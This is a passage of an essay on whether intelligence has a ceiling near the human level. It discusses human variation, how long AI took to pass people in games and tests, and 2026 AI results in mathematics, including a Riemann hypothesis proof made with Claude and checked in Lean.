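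In people, harmful mutations could be the equivalent of the broken fuel tanks. Every child has some mutations that neither parent had, and a few of them may make the brain work slightly worse. Natural selection removes harmful mutations while new ones keep arising. Suppose a mutation arises in one of every 100,000 copies of a gene per generation, and selection removes 1% of the mutated copies each generation. The two processes balance when about one copy in 1,000 has the mutation. A person's combined burden of harmful mutations is called their mutational load, and it varies from person to person.

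This balance depends on how often mutations arise and how strongly selection acts against them, not on how difficult it would be to design a better brain. AI Impacts therefore argues that we should expect a considerable spread in human ability whether or not intelligence is easy to improve, so the spread is weak evidence either way.

The theory may also solve a puzzle about brain size. According to *Scaling laws vs individual differences* (2022), if ability rose as slowly with size in human brains as it does in AI models, the natural variation in brain size would produce only small differences in IQ. One reader responded by comparing people to copies of an AI model running on faulty hardware, where some chips multiply numbers wrongly, each in its own way, and random noise has replaced an occasional layer of the network. The faults cancel out when averaged over a whole species, so the effect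 of brain size is visible in the average, but they can hide it among individuals.

Brain imaging gives this some support. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes a 2009 study in which people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs. In another study, of 29 people, those whose brain areas communicated most directly and quickly had the best working memory. These are correlations, and the second sample was small, but they suggest that how well a brain is wired matters as well as its size.

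If mutational load causes most of the spread in intelligence among people, the most intelligent people could be near the limit of the human design. Minds with a different design might still have a higher limit.

### A hundred standard deviations

The physicist Stephen Hsu thinks that people are far from even the limit of the human design. Alexander reports Hsu's estimate that genetic engineering, carried to its logical conclusion, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. At 15 IQ points per standard deviation, that would be an IQ of 1,600, though Alexander puts it at about 1,000.

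Coin tosses show how such a large number can arise. Suppose intelligence depends on 10,000 genetic variants whose effects simply add up, and each person has an even chance of getting the better version of each one. The average person has 5,000 of the better versions, with a standard deviation of

√10,000 ÷ 2 = 50.

Someone five standard deviations above average, who is rarer than one in a million, has only 5,250. Someone with all 10,000 would be a hundred standard deviations above average.

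With N variants, the maximum is √N standard deviations above average. If only 25 variants mattered, the maximum would be five standard deviations above average, and about 240 people alive today would have reached it. So whether the best people are near the limit of the human design depends heavily on how many variants matter. Geneticists generally think that thousands of variants affect intelligence.

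The argument is weakest in assuming that the effects keep adding up. Geneticists estimate them from people with fairly ordinary mixtures of variants, and nobody has seen a brain with even 6,000 of the better versions. If two variants help by correcting the same weakness, their benefits can't simply be added. Others might improve thinking but harm health. The same calculation for height, with a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, gives a person 7 metres taller than average, whose heart and bones would surely fail.

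Breeders have nevertheless pushed some traits far outside their original range. Modern broiler chickens grow to about four times the weight of 1950s birds of the same age, although many have leg and heart problems. Such gains make it plausible that human intelligence could go well beyond the highest level seen so far, but they don't support a figure as high as a hundred standard deviations. That would be an IQ of 1,600, which doesn't have a clear meaning because IQ scores compare people with the rest of the population.

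### How long machines take to cross the human range

If the human range were narrow, a steadily improving program would quickly go from poor human performance to the best. In the games researchers have studied most, this took decades. Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to beyond the best humans, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the same range, according to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

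Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw such histories, and in 2017 he compared several explanations for them. He thought mutational load could explain why people vary, but not why the gap between an average person and Einstein is so large compared with the gap between a mouse and an average person.

Another possibility was that the brain isn't built for tasks like chess. Alexander imagines a child whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft, a block-building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one inside the game. Poor chess players may be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while strong ones use theirs more directly. But driving relies on abilities that the brain did evolve for, and self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. They later improved, and by 2022 Aaronson understood that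 the best prototypes were very nearly as safe as people.

Alexander also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average in the human range. He found it surprising that the average would fall there so often. One reader suggested that this happens because people only hold contests between humans and machines when both have a chance of winning.

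The explanation that seemed best to Alexander was that people are vastly more intelligent than other animals. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine would then make most of its progress within the human range. This would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, so intelligence might be easy to increase further once the basic design existed. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but is easy to make bigger.

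Recent crossings of the human range have been much faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses technical and scientific tests to put people and AI models on one scale. On this scale, the best models passed the average person in December 2022, educated people working outside their own field in February 2024, and experts in May 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts scored 65% and the best model 39% in late 2023. Models overtook the experts within about a year.

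The table lists these beside the older cases, including several from AI Impacts (2020) and its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

| Task | Part of the human range | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to beyond the best | 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to beyond the best | More than 30 years |
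| Checkers | Beginner to beyond the best | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a computer strategy game | Beginner to strong professional | About 20 years |
| Diagnosing eye disease from images | Just below expert to expert | About 10 years |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |
| Technical and scientific tests | Average person to expert | 2.4 years |
| International Olympiad in Informatics | Middling contestant to beyond the best | 2 years |
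| Graduate-level science questions | Well below expert to above expert | About 1 year |

Some of the recent crossings cover only a small part of the human range. An average contestant at the informatics Olympiad, a programming contest for teenagers, is far better than most programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system was in the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 and the 98th in 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) describes a different system that scored 535 out of 600 in 2026, while the best human scored 498.

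Years are also a poor measure of the width of the human range, because AI crosses the same range in fewer years when progress is faster. If computing power doubled every two years, it grew about 24-million-fold during the 49 years that chess took. Recently, by one rough estimate, more computation and better methods together have improved AI training as much as a tenfold increase in computation every year would, or about 260-fold in 2.4 years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of AI ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

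Measuring skills separately gives results that support Alexander's idea about averages. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates that by late August, AI models had passed every group of people on tests of scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not experts, though four of the ten runs of the analysis put them below the average person. The trend suggested that they would pass the best performers on puzzles in mid-2028. The models' lead in knowledge comes largely from breadth of recall. On one chemistry test, experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%.

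A wide spread among people doesn't show that there is a lot of room above them. In chess, about 2,100 rating points separate a beginner from Magnus Carlsen at his peak, but only about 770 separate Carlsen from Stockfish, if human and engine ratings are comparable. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* suggests that the best chess players are closer to optimal play than to the median human.

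Once a machine has passed the best people at a task, though, we don't need the spread among people to show that there was room above them. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in the algorithm division of the AtCoder programming finals in July 2026, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved. The system scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. A year earlier, OpenAI's models hadn't been good enough to enter that division.

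### What limits a brain

The biological limits on human brains are a more direct argument for room above people than the spread is. Aaronson points out that a baby's head had to fit through the birth canal, and that people had to carry their brains and find enough food for them. The brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, and in newborns it uses 65%. None of these limits applies to a computer in a warehouse. Aaronson adds that skill at algebraic number theory did not help our ancestors survive, so evolution did not select for it.

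*How good are humans at mathematics?* also argues from history that people were only just capable of civilisation, since our species existed for hundreds of thousands of years before developing it. Technology then advanced too fast for evolution to make people much cleverer. If so, people are close to the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation, and it would be odd if that were also the highest level possible. The long delay might have had other causes, such as small populations or an unstable climate. Even if the argument holds for typical people, the best mathematicians may be well above the minimum.

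Some neuroscientists think evolution had already reached diminishing returns. Larger brains need longer connections between neurons, which signals take longer to cross. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but according to Scientific American, doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and raises the speed by only about 40%. Smaller neurons could sit closer together, but very thin fibres are unreliable. The tiny channels that trigger a signal sometimes open by accident, and in a thin fibre a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest fibres probably misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire more than a hundred times a second. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin concludes that the thinnest fibres are close to the physical limit. For the brain as a whole, he expects diminishing returns rather than a hard ceiling.

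These are limits on brains made of neurons. Evolution has to adapt existing parts, but engineers can change materials, supply more power and add more machines. Chips have noise and energy limits too, but transistors switch about a billion times as fast as neurons fire.

Bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look very different, but the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth says that their circuits for vision, smell, navigation and remembering events have the same basic arrangement. When separate lines of evolution arrive at the same solution, there may be little left to improve. But animals have depended on those abilities for hundreds of millions of years, and they haven't depended on mathematics in the same way. The nearest thing to a biological ceiling is therefore in perception and navigation, and we would least expect one in mathematics.

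### Can people understand everything?

The physicist David Deutsch calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can in principle understand anything that has an explanation. On this view, a machine could be faster or have more memory than a person, but there is no higher kind of understanding for it to reach.

People differ greatly in what they understand, which is the obvious objection to the idea that a mind above some threshold can understand everything. Very few people could follow Terence Tao's research, so if there is such a threshold, most people seem to be below it. It would be strange if it fell just below the level of the greatest mathematicians. If there is no threshold, Tao presumably has limits too.

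Someone who agrees with Deutsch can reply that other people would just need longer. Many people might be able to understand one of Tao's theorems if they had a lifetime to work on it, no need to earn a living, and experts to answer their questions. Nobody has tried this experiment, and success would show only that a person could follow a proof, which is usually much easier than finding one.

Even if Deutsch's claim were true, universality would limit the kinds of things a mind can understand, but not how much it can work out in a year. General-purpose computers can all run the same programs if they have enough memory, but a home computer from 1980 would need centuries for work that a modern laptop does in an afternoon. Similarly, a theory that took a person 10,000 years to understand would be out of reach in practice.

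### Ability and the logarithm of computation

Even if there is plenty of room above people, a machine may need a very large amount of computation to use it. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that in a well-known set of results on language models, halving the prediction error took about a million times as much computation. That is 20 doublings, each of which reduced the error by about 3.4%.

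An informal estimate from 2026 relates training computation to IQ points. AI models' success rate on a typical test rises from 10% to 90% with roughly a tenfold increase in training computation, counting better methods as extra computation. On human IQ tests, the chance of answering a typical question correctly rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Matching the two curves suggests that each tenfold increase in computation is worth about 50 points, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. The table shows how much computation each higher IQ would take, relative to an IQ of 100.

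| IQ | At 25 points per tenfold increase | At 50 points | At 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10^4 times | 100 times | 10 times |
| 300 | 10^8 times | 10^4 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 | 10^36 times | 10^18 times | 10^9 times |

If each tenfold increase in computation adds 50 IQ points, and computation grows tenfold every year, it would take 18 years to reach an IQ of 1,000. Training data would also have to grow about a billionfold. Progress would probably run into limits on power and chips long before then. By this estimate, the highest level possible in the solar system is around 2,000, which would use most of the sun's energy. Levels of 200 or 300 look much easier to reach.

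By this estimate, the range from an IQ of 55 to 145 would correspond to about a 63-fold difference in computation, but a brain 1.4 times as large would gain only about 7 points. Most of the spread among people would therefore have to come from how well their brains use what they have, as Grace's rocket cars suggest.

The conversion is very uncertain. How steeply scores rise depends partly on the mix of easy and hard questions, which test designers choose partly so that AI doesn't master a test too soon. On one set of unpublished IQ questions, AI models gained only 15 to 20 points a year, well below 50, though their uneven abilities may have lowered their scores. Pinker's objection to extrapolating IQ beyond the human range also applies here. The estimate assumes that anyone with a 100-point lead over another can reliably solve many problems that the other reliably fails. If that is right,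 ability grows slowly with computation, but each further 100 points could still greatly expand what a machine can do.

Computation could also grow faster than it does now. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a median guess that effective computation would grow a millionfold in the first year after AI systems take over the work of improving AI. At 50 IQ points for each tenfold increase, that would add 300 points. Developers could instead use some of the gain to run more copies of a system or to run it faster, and each copy would then gain fewer points.

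## Has AI gone beyond the best human mathematicians?

In January 2026 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, judged that AI models could solve problems of about contest difficulty. Alberto (2026) points out in *The Month AI Conquered Math* that this estimate was out of date by May. In November an AI model supplied crucial steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. AI is now better than any person at solving open problems that somebody has already stated precisely. It is less clear where this advantage comes from, and so how far it would extend to other kinds of work.

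### From contest problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The first important result came on 20 May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1+c), where c is a positive constant. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist Tim Gowers as saying he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation" if a person had written it.

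In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to refute the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. In one dimension, the map 3x + 2 has the same slope everywhere, and (x − 2)/3 undoes it. In higher dimensions the Jacobian determinant takes the place of the slope. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. Alpöge and Claude found a map that meets this condition but can't be undone, because it turns different inputs into the same output.

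The same month, AFP reported that AI systems from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had scored full marks at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Seven of the 666 human contestants also scored full marks, according to NDTV. A gold medal had been AI's most prominent achievement a year earlier, but by July research problems were the harder test for these systems.

OpenAI published ten more results in August. In September it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, which its model had found in 88 hours. On 6 October it released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27%.

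One of the October papers came close to the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes are below a number x, and its maximum error depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. Ignoring factors that grow slowly, the October paper limits the error to about x^(7/8), while the Riemann hypothesis implies a limit of about √x. For x = 10^24, below which there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes, these limits are 10^21 and 10^12. Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November.

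### How Alpöge and Claude divided the work

The proof builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, and a zero counts several times if the curve is very flat there. So if every solution of an equation is a zero of the polynomial that counts ten times, the equation has at most ten solutions. Stepanov found these repeated zeros with calculus, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way.

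Alpöge's substitute was a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which imitates the effect of a repeated zero. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he credits himself with the substitute and Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. Claude's answer was √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over the numbers up to a million needs a chain of about 1,000 lifts. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Alpöge mentions tens of such contributions and writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

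The work took about six weeks. According to CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu*, Alpöge set the direction and Claude did much of the technical work, in a field where Alpöge says he has little expertise. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". AI may also have supplied part of the starting point, since Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result based on Stepanov's method. He hasn't published his prompts or how much computing he used, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, so his is the only account of who did what.

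An earlier attempt gives some idea of how Claude performed without an expert directing it. In the summer Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. All 650 ideas from its first round failed, but *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) describes progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. James Maynard of Oxford told TechSpot that he saw no way to get from these methods to the full hypothesis. By November OpenAI had published new ideas, an expert was choosing the direction, and Claude itself may have improved. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much each of these mattered.

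People might have proved the hypothesis without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years, using a completely different approach. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps, though Masullo himself said it was not fit to submit. If the draft is correct, AI's advantage on this problem was speed. Six weeks is about a hundredth of 12 years, although Alpöge had been preparing for the problem since he was a student.

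### A third of the best-known problems in six months

A few famous proofs don't show how quickly mathematics is advancing as a whole. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December. That is more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together, and the previous record for a single year was four.

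AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives another baseline. Among conjectures notable enough to appear on Wikipedia, about half were still open a century after they were proposed. At that rate, mathematicians would resolve about 0.35 of 100 problems in six months. The 2026 rate was about 90 times as high.

The number of mentions measures how much mathematicians care about a problem, not how hard it is. AI companies choose famous problems partly for the publicity, so the rate among obscure ones may be different. The recent wave also includes proofs that people found with heavy AI assistance, so the count measures the combined progress of people and machines.

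As recently as August, the evidence had looked much weaker. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* examined lists of problems that mathematicians had drawn up before AI could do research, such as David Hilbert's problems of 1900 and the Millennium problems, and found only three that AI had helped to solve in 2026. Submissions of combinatorics papers to one large archive had nearly doubled, from 377 in January to 743 in July, but not every paper necessarily contains a discovery.

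METR also tracked ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n^ω steps, so a lower ω means a faster method for very large matrices. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered the best known value by only 0.0024, to about 2.3713, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. Two months later, OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a drop about fifty times as large. METR had warned that AI companies might be making discoveries they hadn't disclosed.

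### Broader knowledge

Many of the solutions connect distant areas of mathematics. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture used algebraic number theory, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. GeekWeek's *AI przejmuje kontrolę nad królową nauk. To koniec matematyki, jaką znamy* (2026) describes many of the October papers the same way and attributes them to a store of knowledge no single person could have.

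Suppose mathematics had 60 fields and a problem needed methods from two of them. There are 1,770 possible pairs. A mathematician who is expert in three fields can try three pairs alone. Experts can collaborate, but first one of them has to suspect that the other's field is relevant. A model that knows all 60 fields moderately well can consider every pair.

Mathematicians often say that each of them uses the same few tricks again and again. Roman Sauer, whose comments appear in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), has a trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over a long time. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be further apart. A model trained on Sauer's papers and those of other mathematicians can use his trick along with theirs.

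If AI's main advantage is breadth, it may be working through a backlog of connections that specialists missed. Progress could slow once it has found most of them, though every new method creates more possible connections to try.

### More attempts

In late 2025 Terence Tao told Live Science that AI would soon be able to sweep through thousands of conjectures, and that this would look impressive because a few of the ones it solved might be famous. AI could get these results with a low success rate if it attempted enough problems, so we need to know how often it fails to judge how capable it is.

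In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's estimate that the tokens needed to find its ten August solutions would cost about $2,000 at public prices, or $200 per problem. This figure is misleading because it leaves out the problems the model failed to solve, and OpenAI didn't publish how many there were. Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. At those rates, if each failure cost as much as a success, each solution cost between $4,000 and $20,000. That is 20 to 100 times the apparent price, though still less than a mathematician's annual salary.

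Some other results include the total number of problems. The table lists FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set that Epoch AI chose because mathematicians want the answers, and two attempts by Google DeepMind on Erdős's problems.

| Problems | Attempted | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems, by August | 50 | 3 | 6% |
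| OpenAI, October | 4,000 | 372, of which about 234 fully | 9.3%, or 5.9% fully |

The problems differ too much in difficulty for the rise to be a reliable trend. Epoch AI is also stricter than most about which solutions it counts. It left out one joint solution by people and AI because the people couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. OpenAI hasn't said which of its 4,000 problems remained unsolved, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so we can't tell whether the unsolved ones have something in common.

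Still, one success in about eleven problems is a very high rate for questions that had defeated specialists, some for decades. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, notes that the model mostly worked from a single prompt and used about three hours' worth of computing per solution on average. People had also made many attempts at these problems. Gowers told The Decoder that GPT-5.6 Pro had twice solved a problem on its first try after he had spent considerable time on it.

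The number of problems attempted understates how much the models search, because they can try hundreds of ideas on one problem, as Claude did with the zeta function. So search contributes to their success, but the models also need good judgement about which ideas to pursue.

Counterexamples are another test of this explanation. A single counterexample refutes a conjecture, and a computer can often check it quickly, so a system that relied mainly on many quick attempts should produce a lot of them. But among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. In OpenAI's October release they made up 21%.

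Mathematicians disagree even about the Jacobian counterexample. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thought it was exactly what people should expect from AI. He pointed out that there are a lot of polynomials and that machines can check far more of them than people can, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

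Counting the possibilities supports Tao's view. Suppose a machine checks only sets of three polynomials in three variables, with no term above the fifth degree and every coefficient equal to −1, 0 or 1. Each polynomial has 56 possible terms, so there are 3^168 sets, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. Claude must have narrowed the search enormously, with or without Alpöge's help.

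### Deeper insight

It is hard to say what would count as deeper insight than a person's, but one sign would be an idea that experts had not had and that proves useful on other problems. The work on Erdős's conjecture passes this test, since a group of mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known conjecture. According to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Μαθηματικά και τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney thinks the Jacobian counterexample showed that mathematicians had been approaching that problem in the wrong way.

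Williamson contrasts this with a result on Hadamard matrices a month later, which was an enormous advance but gave no indication of how the AI had achieved it. Bryna Kra, a former president of the American Mathematical Society, says that the ideas are buried in the AI proofs she has examined. If so, mathematicians will have to extract those ideas before judging how deep they are.

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) observed in July that even the best AI results had applied known techniques, and that developing a new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. The October paper on the zeta function doesn't clearly develop a new theory. Leech and colleagues note that its stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who says nobody had imagined proving a result this strong without also proving the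 Riemann hypothesis.

In March Tao had said a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two areas that nobody had linked. From Alpöge's description, the second seems closer to what happened. But Alpöge hasn't written out the argument for people to read, and in a footnote he warned that his account of Claude's part "might make zero sense".

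Broader knowledge is the explanation with the most direct evidence so far, and making many quick attempts helps a model use that knowledge. The results also show the kind of insight mathematicians admire in one another, but they don't establish that AI has ideas no person could have. These explanations overlap, since much of what mathematicians call insight is seeing which known idea fits a problem, and someone who knows more ideas has more to choose from.

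### What a proof checker adds

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. AI developers can use Lean in reinforcement learning by rewarding a model whenever its proof passes the check. The model starts from people's proofs but isn't limited by them, because it can move on to harder theorems, including ones that no person has proved.

A checker also makes a model useful even when its success rate is low. Suppose a model makes 5,000 attempts at a theorem and each has a 0.1% chance of being right. On average five will be right, and the chance that at least one is right is 99.3%. If human referees read them all and accept 1% of the bad proofs, they will approve about 50 bad proofs along with the five good ones. Lean should reject all the bad ones without anyone reading them.

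This is why mathematicians could trust a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody fully understood. The proof was written in 17 million lines of Lean. *The Strange, Dark Tale* (Singal, 2026) recounts that within a day, the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library of theorems announced "full confidence" in it. Others soon shortened the proof to 76,000 lines.

People still have to check that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they wanted. The website Left to Solve, where volunteers set AI agents to work on open problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some agents had produced valid proofs of statements that were mistranslated into Lean. This check is usually short. OpenAI's October theorem about the zeta function takes nine lines to state,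 although the paper that proves it is 199 pages long.

### Checkable and open-ended work

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does at tasks with checkable answers and how well it does at open-ended ones. If they are right, success in mathematics is a poor guide to what AI will achieve in management, politics or most of science.

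Part of mathematics is open-ended. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding rather than theorems. One of Bessis's best theorems takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Lean can check such a proof, but not whether its definitions were worth making. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), a mathematician doubts that current AI would have thought to ask whether hospital scanners could build a picture from far fewer measurements, which compressed sensing made possible, though nobody has tested this.

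Claude's writing seems to support the same view. Alpöge said that when he asked Claude to explain the proof in words, it produced 250,000 pages of unreadable "slop". But Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that he later called the 250,000 pages "a joke", so it is hard to know how much weight to give the story. The same article mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens and failed to get a realistic quantum theory of gravity. Physicists have also failed after trying for about a century, so this doesn't show that AI is worse at physics than people.

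Some evidence counts against a sharp division. Most of OpenAI's October results came without a complete proof in Lean. By 10 October the company had withdrawn three and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. None of the three had a Lean proof, so the checker clearly helps, but the model could also write long arguments that held up without it. When Claude failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer, it found a related question it could answer. Andrew Sutherland of MIT took this as evidence that AI can do interesting research as well as solve the problems people give it.

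AI has also advanced quickly at forecasting, which is further from mathematics. In Metaculus's contests, bots went from well behind the professionals to almost level with them in little more than a year. No computer can check a forecast when it is made, but the outcome is known within months, and developers can train AI on questions whose outcomes they already know. Forecasting therefore lies somewhere between proofs, which a computer can check, and questions with no agreed answer.

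Easily checked answers don't guarantee rapid progress either. METR's note looked at the chess engine Stockfish, programs that solve large scheduling and planning problems, and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Anyone can measure an improvement in these within hours or days, yet progress hadn't clearly sped up in any of them by August. Companies may have spent less on them or kept their discoveries private. The exponent of matrix multiplication was on the same list, and it fell sharply two months later.

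AI is more reliable on tasks where a computer can check its work than on other tasks, but it is much harder to show that this gap is growing. Researchers would have to measure performance on both kinds of task on a common scale. They can count solved mathematics problems, but they rely mostly on expert opinion to judge whether a question is good or an explanation is clear.

### Mathematics and a general ceiling

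Chess is evidence against the argument that the best people in a field must be near its limit, and mathematics is stronger evidence. Some of the most capable people alive had worked on these problems, with precise feedback and centuries of literature, but solved fewer than one of the top 100 a year. Mathematicians also pool their discoveries in a way that chess players don't.

The results don't show that AI has better mathematical intuition than Tao. Chess networks playing without search were probably weaker than the best people, but the published accounts of the 2026 proofs don't separate pattern recognition from search. A model with somewhat worse intuition than a leading mathematician, but far more knowledge and thousands of attempts, might have produced many of the same theorems. In that case, pattern recognition could have a ceiling near the human level even though mathematical achievement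 does not.

Mathematics has some proven ceilings. Since 1970 mathematicians have known that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. One of OpenAI's October papers extends this to solutions in fractions. Particular equations can still be easy, such as y² = x³ − 2, which has the solution x = 3, y = 5. A better mathematician, human or machine, can decide more of these equations.

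Missing data doesn't explain these limits, because someone who wants to prove a theorem has everything relevant on the page or can derive it. Mathematics therefore has no irreducible error of the kind that limits a weather forecast. In physics, by contrast, two theories can both be mathematically sound and make different predictions, so even a system that could derive every consequence of each would need an experiment to find out which was true.

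## Would a ceiling near human level rule out superintelligence?

If the sceptics are right about pattern recognition, no machine will ever judge a chess position, a proof idea or a patient's symptoms at a glance much better than the best person can. But a machine with only human-level judgement could still think faster than any person, run in many copies and remember far more. Some writers think these advantages would be enough for superintelligence.

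### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Aaronson designed his example of an Einstein who thinks a thousand times faster to require nothing better than a human mind. A computer could simulate Einstein's brain neuron by neuron, which would give it exactly Einstein's intuition. The real Einstein took about ten years to get from special to general relativity, so the simulation would take about 3.7 days. In one calendar year it would get a thousand years of thought, all at Einstein's peak.

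Aaronson then adds von Neumann, the mathematician Ramanujan, Jane Austen and Pinker, and lets them work with thousands of copies of themselves and one another. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster would do a million years of thinking every year. Aaronson expects that people would soon have little intellectual work left except to understand and carry out what the simulations proposed. He thinks that is enough to call them superintelligent. His argument assumes that a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does, but not that anyone will ever simulate a brain. He expects real AI to work differently.

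Pinker replied that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". He was less impressive on quantum physics, and in the early 1950s he said that only a world government could save mankind from destroying itself. Bertrand Russell proposed to secure peace by threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs until it accepted such a government. If either man had thought faster, he would have given the same advice sooner.

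This is a good objection to calling a sped-up Einstein superintelligent, since the word usually means exceeding the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It is weaker when applied to a team of the best people from every field. But even the best people may have poor judgement on some questions, such as how to bring about world peace, and the team might do no better on those.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a different doubt in the comments. He would expect a mediocre physicist of 1910 who rejected both relativity and atoms, if sped up a thousandfold, to produce thousands of mediocre papers. He therefore doubted that anyone could say how much a faster Einstein would have achieved beyond the famous papers. Aaronson had conceded that Einstein might not have added much in a thousand years at his peak, but called this "a radical, non-obvious position".

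Einstein's life gives Davis some support, because he spent his last three decades looking for a unified theory of physics and didn't find one. A thousand copies of him might not have found one either, because they could all have shared his blind spots and pursued the same bad idea. A varied team is less likely to get stuck this way, for the same reason that a majority vote helps only when the voters make different mistakes.

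### Memory, tools and diffuse regularities

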